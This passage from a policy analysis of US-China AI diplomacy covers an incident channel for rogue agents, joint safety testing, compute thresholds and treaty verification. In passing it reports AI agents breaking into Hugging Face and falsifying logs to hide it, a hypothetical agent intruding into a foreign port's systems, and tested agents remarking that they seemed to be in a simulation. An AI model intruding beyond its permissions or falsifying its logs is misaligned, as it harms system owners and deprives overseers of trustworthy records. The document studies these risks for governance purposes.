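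1. Friday, 11 pm in Washington (Saturday noon in Beijing): the company confirms that its agent is inside a foreign system. American law gives it two hours to inform the government.
2. Saturday, 1 am: a duty officer in Washington compares the report with the agreed threshold. An alert is due if an agent has entered a system that runs an essential service without permission, or if the company cannot confirm that it has stopped the agent.
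3. By 3 am: the duty officer sends a written alert to a counterpart in Beijing, then telephones to make sure that it has arrived.
4. By 4 am: the Chinese officer acknowledges the alert, without having to comment on it.
5. By 3 pm (Sunday, 4 am in Beijing): China replies. It reports whether the port has found the agent, whether the agent is still active and what further information the port needs.
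6. Within 30 days: the United States sends a written account of the causes and the repairs.

The threshold depends on access because the sender can judge whether access occurred. The company can see where its agent went, but only the port can tell whether the cranes stopped. If the rule required serious harm, the American officer would have to ask China whether the alert was necessary before sending it. China should also be able to start the process, since its port may notice the agent before the company realizes it has intruded.

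A more serious alert would skip some of these steps. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Triolo expects technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety bodies, to handle ordinary alerts. They would have to work in shifts, since Friday night in Washington is already the weekend in Beijing.

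The notice has to be useful to the port without giving away too much.

| Subject | What the United States discloses | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and whether anyone can download it | Weights and training data |
| Task | A short description of what the agent was meant to do | Its full instructions |
| Activity | Times, network addresses and accounts it used | Complete logs |
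| Way in | The software it exploited and any available repair | Working attack code |
| Control | Whether the company has stopped it, and how sure it is | How the company monitors its agents |

China would withhold information too. It could confirm that the port had removed the agent without revealing the network's layout, how it detects intruders or what other intruders it found while looking for the agent.

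The fourth row would cause the most trouble. If the agent found a flaw that nobody else knew about, American intelligence agencies might want to keep it secret for their own use. But omitting it from the notice would leave the port exposed, along with any American port that ran the same software. A rule could let the sender delay this item for a few days while the software's maker prepares a fix.

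China might also suspect that the "accident" was an American attack. A statement that no government had directed the agent would do little to reassure it. The times and addresses would help more, because the port could compare them with its own records. The company's evidence could also be wrong. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, VOA reported, so the first notice would have to separate what the company has confirmed from what appears only in its logs.

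The incident channel is probably the easiest technical agreement on AI for the United States and China to reach, because it requires little trust and does not limit what either country can build. If they cannot agree on a threshold and a deadline for it, they are unlikely to agree on inspections.

### Whether this counts as progress

Part of the case for real progress is that the United States and China had agreed on little before, but by September 2026 they had agreed on nearly identical wording and a practically useful idea. Singer argues that conditions are better than in 2024 because China has invested more in AI safety. For example, Shanghai AI Lab has written its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

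Support from the two presidents also gives the officials who would do the detailed work political cover for practical exchanges, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety. The details may already exist, since two governments can write an operating manual for a channel without publishing it.

No published AI text between the United States and China contains a threshold, a reporting deadline or a way to check compliance. Their 2024 statement set out a norm, and their September texts set up talks and promised a channel. The results from Shenzhen are spoken remarks that the two sides report differently. The American-led UN resolution of 2024 at least encourages testing and incident reporting.

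In September, the same two governments agreed on more favourable tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction, so the format of their talks is unlikely to be what limits agreement on AI. The obstacle must be what they are willing to promise, or how little time they have spent on the subject. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, leans towards the first explanation. He said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

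Kimmel asked two small groups to rate 12 possible topics for the dialogue. One had seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and the other had six people involved in AI safety or unofficial dialogues. Both groups found the topics valuable, but the former officials gave only two a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample was small and drawn from one diplomat's contacts, and none of the former officials was Chinese.

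Kimmel also warns that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting. A dialogue gives each government a result to announce after a difficult summit and lets it appear responsible, and drawn-out talks can delay binding rules.

It is too early to decide between these readings. By early December, ten weeks had passed since the September announcement, while the 1963 hotline agreement was signed eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. At that pace, the two governments would have written terms for the AI channel by about May 2027. Theory and some history support the claim that small groups agree on more detail, but there is no example from AI yet.

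### Chips, the trade truce and the two presidents

The talks could easily collapse over something other than AI safety. In 2022, China suspended talks on climate change and several military and law enforcement dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States the next year, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line meant for such crises. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call. An incident channel would face the same danger when relations were bad, which is when the two countries would need it most.

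Export controls are the most likely reason for the talks to break down, though the talks survived a new restriction in November. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. Instead, on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the presidents met anyway and Xi called for more coordination on AI safety.

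Experts in both countries want to keep chips separate from AI safety. Singer and Sheehan both reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments, and Sun Chenghao told AFP that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere. The two governments have instead put the AI dialogue inside their trade consultations, and Bessent leads for the United States on both. His department and the National Security Council also directed and wrote the November chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

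This arrangement gives the AI talks senior officials who meet often and can speak for their presidents. It also makes cooperation on AI safety an obvious thing to withhold during a dispute over tariffs or chips. A channel run by technical staff, with its own rules and budget, would be harder to use as leverage, though China could still order its staff not to answer.

The progress of 2026 also owes a lot to two men. Trump described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". He went from rejecting them to announcing them in eight weeks, so he could presumably change his mind again, and he must leave office in January 2029. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University took Trump's friendly tone in Shenzhen as a sign that losses in the midterm elections had not changed his basic approach to China. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see shifting politics in Washington as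 a threat to the détente.

Routine helps an arrangement survive a change of leaders. John F. Kennedy died less than three months after the Moscow hotline opened, and Khrushchev lost power the following year, but their successors used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The United States and China hold regular military talks on safety at sea. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how both sides had followed agreed rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and settled the agenda for a 2027 meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). Such a routine can be interrupted. China cancelled the talks in 2022, but when it resumed them in 2024, officials had an agreed set of rules to return to.

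The AI dialogue has no such rules yet, and it may face its first difficulty soon. Bessent said in September that the two countries would extend their trade truce, due to expire on 10 November, by two months, to about 10 January 2027. If the truce lapses and officials keep drafting terms for the incident channel, that will show that the AI talks are somewhat independent of the trade consultations in which they take place.

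## Who does the technical work: safety institutes, standards bodies and verification research

To write terms for the incident channel, or for anything more ambitious, American and Chinese officials would need definitions, test methods and ways to check each other's reports. Government testers, engineers' committees and a small group of researchers are already working on all three. China and the United States both belong to the main standards bodies, but only the United States belongs to the international network that tests AI models.

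### The network of safety institutes

Nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 so that their testing bodies could compare methods. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. About a year later, members met in San Diego, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

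China had no AI safety institute when the network began. Early in 2025, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* described China's part in the network's meetings and tests as uncertain. That February, a coalition of Chinese universities and research centres launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) during the Paris AI summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. It did not test models itself, but some of its members did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

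Politics is a likelier reason than this structure for China still being outside the network. Canada and France also built their institutes out of existing organisations, and both are members. Singer and colleagues expected cooperation with the United States to be difficult because the Trump administration was more interested in AI's opportunities than its dangers and because attitudes had hardened in both countries.

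CnAISDA nonetheless held a closed workshop in Shanghai in July 2026 on testing advanced AI and on how countries might recognise each other's safety standards. More than 70 people attended, including members of American and British delegations to a conference in the city, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). The organisers' account mentions no agreed test method.

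China is also writing its own tests. The same month, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions) covering 31 risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six main subjects as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Biological weapons and loss of control are not among the six, though they could be among the 31 risks. The longer the two countries develop tests separately, the harder it will be to compare the results.

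### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint exercises. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the first. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third.

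| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | United States, UK, Singapore | Mainly Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models |
| Languages | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Ten | Nine, for fraud and data leaks |
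| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Requests involving crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to bypass safeguards | Fraud, leaks of private information and hacking exercises |

Neither power took part in the second or third exercise, although the testers in the third used American software for one of the hacking tests. The exercises were mainly about how to test. All three used models or tasks that were some way behind the most advanced systems, so they are weak evidence of how dangerous those systems are.

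Testers can easily get different results for the same model. On the school maths problems, Singapore first reported that the model got 89.9% right, while the United States reported 96.4%. The teams compared their code and the model's complete answers, and found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and used different methods to pick out the final answer. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

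The gap was larger for reading comprehension. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions.

The second exercise also raised the question of who should mark the answers. The testers used another AI model as a judge and then had people check its work. The AI judge and the people disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the tested model had begun with a warning but then given harmful advice, and the AI judge had passed the answer because of the warning.

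Local law also affected the results. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would violate the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

In the third exercise, the models acted as agents, using simulated tools such as email and bank accounts. They behaved safely much less often than models had in the earlier conversational tests. The better of the two agents tested for fraud and leaks passed about 46% of its tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. People and AI judges disagreed on 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Some agents wrote that they seemed to be in a simulation, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside one.

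### Why test methods come before thresholds

Suppose governments agree that any model scoring above 80 on a certain test needs extra safeguards before release. Based on the reading results from the first exercise, the same model would have needed safeguards in Washington but not in London or Singapore, even though the governments had agreed on the same threshold.

The three institutes resolved their maths discrepancy because their experts met every week and shared everything. A rival might refuse to hand over its code. It might also want a low score, which it could get without falsifying anything by giving the model poor instructions. An agreement on a threshold therefore also has to specify the instructions, time limits and marking rules.

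It also needs a rule on repeated attempts. On 45 of the 79 tasks in one set of hacking tests, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so whether it "can" do those tasks depends on how many attempts it gets. Seah and colleagues found that some other choices mattered less for the two models in the hacking tests. Doubling the amount of text a model could process or removing one of its tools barely changed its success rate. Negotiators can thus use joint testing to learn which details they have to settle and which they can ignore.

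Even a reliable test score needs interpreting. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite an argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions correctly is easier than helping an amateur make a pathogen. They propose a treaty under which a network of safety institutes could pause the development of models that posed unacceptable risks. But they quote the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as saying that its tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe. An institute with the power to stop a company's model would need stronger evidence than these tests provide.

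The network has started with testing methods. Its members agree that testers should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July 2026 they completed their first guidance document, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's best performance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as advice for independent testers, so following it is optional. Because the document is public, Chinese testers could use it without joining the network.

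### Standards bodies that include both powers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both independent of the UN, have a joint committee on AI known as SC 42. Each country has one member. China's is a government agency, while the United States' is a private institute that also runs the committee's secretariat. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018.

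A standard normally goes through these steps:

1. A national member or another eligible body proposes a project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and several must promise to supply experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The committee circulates the draft, and its members send comments until they largely agree.
4. National members vote on the text over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
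5. If the text needs further technical changes, members vote once more before publication.

Writing a standard often takes about three years. No single country can block a text, unlike in the talks on autonomous weapons. The committee has produced AI standards with both powers taking part. One of these, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including how to assign responsibility, assess risks and keep records. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows it.

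A certificate of that kind shows that a company has a process for dealing with risk, but not that any particular model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on what a model can do. Two companies could both hold the certificate even if one released a model that the other considered far too dangerous.

The ITU does similar work inside the UN. Its members send proposals to a study group, where an editor combines them into a draft. China is very active there, and Chinese companies have proposed standards for facial recognition and other subjects. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, led the agency from 2015 to 2022, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded him. The ITU has also published test methods for AI, including a 2020 standard for measuring the performance of chips that run neural networks, the type of software behind modern AI.

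The UN can therefore do some technical work on AI, but the ITU's speed depends on the subject. Its four-week comment procedure is only for uncontroversial technical texts. Standards with consequences for policy or regulation go through a slower procedure, in which the ITU consults governments and any member state at the final meeting can object. A limit on dangerous AI models would almost certainly need the slower procedure, so the United States or China could stop it.

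Political disputes have held up technical proposals at the ITU before. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed "New IP", a redesign of the basic rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. The United States and European governments opposed it, partly because they feared it would give states more control over the network, and the proposal made no further progress there in its original form.

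Engineers write standards for catastrophic hazards in other industries. The IEC's general standard for electronic safety systems, used in chemical plants and elsewhere, limits how often a safety function may fail. At the strictest level, for systems in continuous use, the limit is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A standards committee could set similar limits for AI if anyone knew how to estimate the chance that a model would help someone make a pathogen, or would escape its operators' control. Moving the work to a different forum would not close that scientific gap.

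For now, the standards bodies could do more good by working on the supporting parts of an agreement, such as a common format for incident reports or a rule for counting the operations in a training run.

### What a limit on training runs would have to say

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, which takes an enormous amount of calculation. The total number of calculations is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and it is easier to limit than knowledge or software because it requires a lot of hardware. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 calculations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, required American companies to report training runs above 10^26.

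Suppose the United States and China agree to notify each other before starting a run of more than 10^26 operations. The text would have to specify at least:

- what counts as one operation, and whether less precise operations count for less
- which stages of training to add together
- which chips and data centres the agreement covers
- how long before the start a government must give notice, and what the notice contains
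- what evidence the other side may examine, and how to protect company secrets
- who can change the threshold, and how often they review it

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in a common format. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If the run gets 40% of the maximum speed, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
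- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 100,000 chips = about 29 days

An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can therefore estimate how soon the site could cross the threshold, but the estimate depends heavily on the equipment. The table keeps the 40% assumption and uses approximate maximum speeds.

| Chip and number format | Operations a second | Chip-days | Days on 100,000 chips |
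|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chip in the example, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10^15 | 2.9 million | 29 |
| Same chip, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 1.4 million | 14 |
| Nvidia A100 (older), 16-bit | 3.1 × 10^14 | 9.3 million | 93 |
| Nvidia H20 (made for export to China), 16-bit | 1.5 × 10^14 | 19 million | 193 |
| Nvidia B200 (newer), 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1.3 million | 13 |

The second row shows the same chip storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16. The calculations are less precise but take half as long. If the agreement counts every operation equally, a company that switches to 8 bits reaches the threshold in half the time. If it counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, the company can do twice as many operations before reaching the threshold. The maximum speed is also open to dispute. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 is about double the one used here because it is based on a shortcut that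 skips half the multiplications in suitable models.

The meaning of "one run" is harder to settle. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, stops, and later continues with another 2 × 10^25. The two parts together exceed the threshold, though neither does alone. On 100,000 of the chips in the example, they would take about 26 days and 6 days. A company could also train a large model that it never releases and use its answers to train a smaller one, which might stay below the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this and other loopholes, including giving a finished model more computing time when people use it, which no limit on training would cover.

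Companies can also spread training across several sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained fairly small models across continents over ordinary internet connections. A rule that covered each data centre separately would miss such a run.

Researchers also disagree about where to put the threshold. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Under the same assumptions, 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations, and a single chip would take the same time to perform 10^21. A treaty with the lower limit could therefore affect a university student, while the higher limit would affect large companies.

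Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so one proposal in the review would have governments reconsider the threshold at least once a year, and another every couple of months.

### What inspectors could check today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking an AI agreement into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the activity a country has declared is what the country claims it is. The second is to make sure that the country has no large undeclared activity. The paper covers only activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

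The table sets out what inspectors could use now for each part of the job and what they would still need.

| What they need to know | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data centres are | Satellite images, building permits, power use, site visits | A reliable way to find small or hidden sites |
| Who has the chips | Sales and trade records | A complete register and signals that confirm each chip's location |
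| Whether a site is training a model | Power and network readings from an operator that cooperates | Readings that a hostile operator cannot fake |
| How many operations a run used | The company's own records | Secure meters on chips, or a way to prove what the chips did |
| Whether a model passed a test | Tests that the company allows | A secure way to test it without exposing its secrets |

Existing methods could already do a fair amount at large declared sites. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use. Software that reads a data centre's power and network activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in research where operators were not trying to fool it. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who are.

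Tracking where chips are is close to practical. A server at a known place can send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites research estimating that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

Measuring what a chip has done is much harder. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. These are also the tools a treaty would need most. If governments signed an agreement today and waited for this hardware, they could not fully check it until between 2032 and 2034.

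China would have good reason to fear that such meters contained a hidden switch or a way to spy, because American companies design most of the leading chips. Devices outside the chips look more promising because both governments could inspect them and fit them to existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches one that would record all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It is only a design, and Baker and colleagues warn that people will probably be able to evade both kinds of device until researchers make much more progress.

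Verification methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, because governments can interview staff, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies without new technology. Nobody knows how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer in a secret state programme would take a far greater risk by reporting a violation than one at an ordinary company.

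Hidden chips may be the weakest point. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's supply of advanced AI chips at about 20.2 million. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings housing only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites with public records, so governments could find more. Still, the 100,000 chips in the worked example are about half a percent of the world's supply.

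Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 or more H100 chips and may miss smaller ones. A site of that size would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations. A government willing to wait that long could therefore break the agreement using a data centre near the limit of what satellites can detect. Lower thresholds make violations harder to detect, because a violation needs fewer chips and inspectors have many more ordinary-looking buildings to consider.

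New chips are easier to track than existing ones because very few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, produces almost all the most advanced AI processors, and three companies make the special memory they use. Under an agreement, governments could track each chip from the factory onwards if they acted before more countries learned to make them. China is trying to build its own industry, partly in response to American export controls.

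Small sites might not need the same attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers excluding data centres with too few chips, or the wrong type, for a large run. This would save a lot of work, but only while companies find it difficult to use many small sites together for one large run.

### Which tasks need governments

Experts could do much of the preparation without a treaty. They could agree on how to count operations, compare test methods and build prototypes of monitoring devices for others to attack. Sheehan suggests using unofficial meetings between American and Chinese specialists for less sensitive subjects. One cheap project would be to repeat the network's first exercise with a Chinese institute. The testers could use a model that anyone can download and ordinary maths or reading questions, so nobody would learn anything dangerous.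 They would find out whether they could get the same score and, if not, whether they were willing to share enough to discover why.

Only governments have the legal authority to compel a company to report a training run, let foreign inspectors into a data centre or decide how to respond to a suspected violation. Scientists can estimate a risk, but governments have to set the threshold for how much of it their countries will accept. Existing inspection methods cannot be used in China or the United States until each government lets the other's inspectors in.

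A third group of tasks could spread the capabilities that an agreement is supposed to control. Examples include testing whether a model can help someone work with pathogens, and listing successful attacks on a model's safeguards, which others could then repeat. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for openness about methods in general but would withhold material of this kind.

Skill at testing models can itself be sensitive. In the first exercise, the American instructions raised the model's reading comprehension score more than nine points above the British result. That was harmless, but the same skill applied to hacking or biology would help a rival get more out of its own models. An agreement needs both sides to test models at their best, which gives them a reason to share the techniques they would most like to keep secret.

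The two governments could avoid some of this by running their own secret tests on the same downloadable model and exchanging only an overall rating, such as low, medium or high. Matching ratings would give each some confidence in the other's tests. If the ratings differed, the testers would struggle to find out why, since the American, British and Singaporean teams had to open their code and records to explain a gap in their results on school maths.

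## How a shared principle becomes a binding or checkable commitment

If the UN is to set principles for AI while smaller groups work out the details, negotiators have to either add definitions and checks to a General Assembly principle or extend a bargain between two rivals to countries that had no part in it. Governments have done both with nuclear weapons. They tried with hacking in 2015, with poor results, and since 2025 some have been trying with AI in nuclear command systems.

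### Outer space, 1963 to 1967

On 13 December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of nine principles for outer space. No state can claim territory in space, for example, and each government is responsible for what its companies do there. About three years later, a treaty repeated most of the principles.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled the substance of this UN principle between themselves before it became law, working out the declaration in private talks. In September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and President John F. Kennedy each told the Assembly that they wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of space, and in October the Assembly welcomed their intention in a separate resolution. Neither country gave up much, because a bomb in orbit is harder to aim and control than a missile on the ground. The United States accepted the pledge without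 inspections because it expected its tracking stations to detect launches and objects in orbit.

In June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each sent a draft treaty to the UN's space committee, which had 28 members and worked by consensus. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Soviet draft covered all of space, and the United States accepted the wider scope. By December the committee had finished the text and the General Assembly had commended it unanimously. The resulting Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. Parties may visit one another's stations on the Moon after giving reasonable notice, but they have no right to inspect a satellite.

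The treaty does not define "orbit", and this mattered within weeks of the treaty taking effect. In November 1967, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union appeared to be developing a weapon that would enter a low orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. He said the weapon would not violate the treaty because it would not complete an orbit.

No country is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, but by the reasoning of Downs and colleagues this is weak evidence that the ban works, since neither power had wanted to. The ban faced a harder test in 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. That December the General Assembly reaffirmed the ban by 167 votes to 4, with Russia against and China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction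 Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Russia's vote did not release it from the treaty, because the 1963 principles had become law. By contrast, a government can drop its support for a General Assembly resolution at any time, as the United States has done on AI.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1961 to 1971

The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons before the superpowers had drafted a treaty. In 1961 it unanimously adopted an Irish resolution under which countries with nuclear weapons would not hand them over and other countries would not acquire them.

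In 1965 the United States presented a draft treaty to the 18-nation forum in Geneva whose delegates had signed the hotline agreement, and the Soviet Union sent its own draft to the General Assembly. The two countries disagreed mainly about whether NATO allies, above all West Germany, could share control of American nuclear weapons. American and Soviet negotiators settled that privately. On 24 August 1967 they gave the Geneva forum separate but identical drafts, with the article on inspections still blank.

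The other members then asked for something in return for giving up nuclear weapons. By June 1968 they had obtained:

- a right to peaceful nuclear technology, with a promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge
- an article committing every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, which the 1967 drafts had mentioned only in the preamble
- a term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one, after which members would decide whether to extend the treaty
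- a Security Council resolution, separate from the treaty, welcoming American, Soviet and British promises of help to a member that faced nuclear attack

The Assembly commended the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had existed since 1957. The technical terms came later, in 1970 and 1971, when a committee open to all the agency's members wrote the standard inspection agreement. That agreement contains measurable detail that the treaty lacks. For example, inspectors may make one routine visit a year to a site with no more than five "effective kilograms" of nuclear material, a measure that adjusts for how useful the material would be in a bomb.

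A UN principle therefore took ten years to become a set of inspection rules. The text moved from the Assembly to the two powers, then to a wider committee, back to the Assembly, and finally to the IAEA. This is the best historical case of separate forums each doing part of the work towards a shared result. It fits the common view only partly, because the most technical text came from the IAEA, a UN-linked body that any UN member could apply to join.

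*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade in chemical weapons control, where the inspectorate, like the IAEA, helps its members with peaceful uses of the technology it polices. The IAEA also reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, so the states with the most to lose from its decisions have a large say in them. The IAEA can inspect and report, but only the Security Council can impose penalties. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002 before the IAEA's inspectors had discovered it, but the inspectors did confirm that Iran had broken the rules.

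Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, which inspectors now check. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The promise to negotiate on disarmament, which has no numerical targets, deadline or inspectors, has held up less well, and members now disagree about it most. Their latest review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus. In October, 150 countries supported a text calling on the nuclear powers to "fully implement their obligations", while China and Russia voted against it and the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*.

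The NPT also required little of its two main drafters, which kept their arsenals. An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international organisation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have preserved American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

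The closest match in AI to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which could suit Washington and Beijing equally well. Other governments would probably want something in return, as they did in 1968. The G77 has already asked for computing power, skills and access to the technology. Washington and Beijing would also have to decide what to do about Chinese models that anyone can download.

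### Hacking, 2015 to 2026

In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace. Under one of them, no state should carry out or knowingly support a cyberattack that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December the General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by the group's report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out.

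All UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021. Nobody can say how often governments comply, because they do not report on themselves, and those accused reject the evidence. The wording also leaves gaps. American officials say Chinese state hackers have entered US power and water networks to prepare for sabotage, which China denies. Even if both sides accepted the facts, they could argue over whether the norm applied, because a hacker who gets in and waits has not yet damaged anything.

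Supporters reply that the norms give victims a common standard to cite when they make accusations together. Russia says that voluntary norms are not enough and wants a binding treaty, but Western governments suspect it of seeking more state control over the internet. The dispute continued in October 2026, when Russia proposed a treaty at the UN based on national sovereignty. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that France called Russia's conduct incompatible with the principles it defends there, and that Ukraine accused it of trying to control or paralyse the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity. Russia described its text as neutral. The United States had joined the consensus on that forum in 2025, insisting in its *Explanation of vote* that the forum add no "exorbitant" costs. After 11 years, diplomats have a place to discuss the principles, but no system for checking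 whether states follow them.

President Barack Obama and Xi made a narrower promise in September 2015 that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies". The UN norms did not cover such theft. The following year, the security company FireEye found that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years, but the decline had begun more than a year before the promise. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and it was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. China was also reorganising its armed forces at the time. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the fall may have been because hackers became more careful.

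In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. In November the leaders of the G20 adopted almost the same wording for all their members, and welcomed the UN experts' report in the same paragraph. But no government added a definition of commercial advantage or a way to examine complaints. Without a definition, it can be hard to tell which thefts are covered, because a stolen aircraft design can help an air force as well as a manufacturer. By the end of 2018, American officials were saying that China had broken its promise, and US prosecutors had charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies. China denied involvement.

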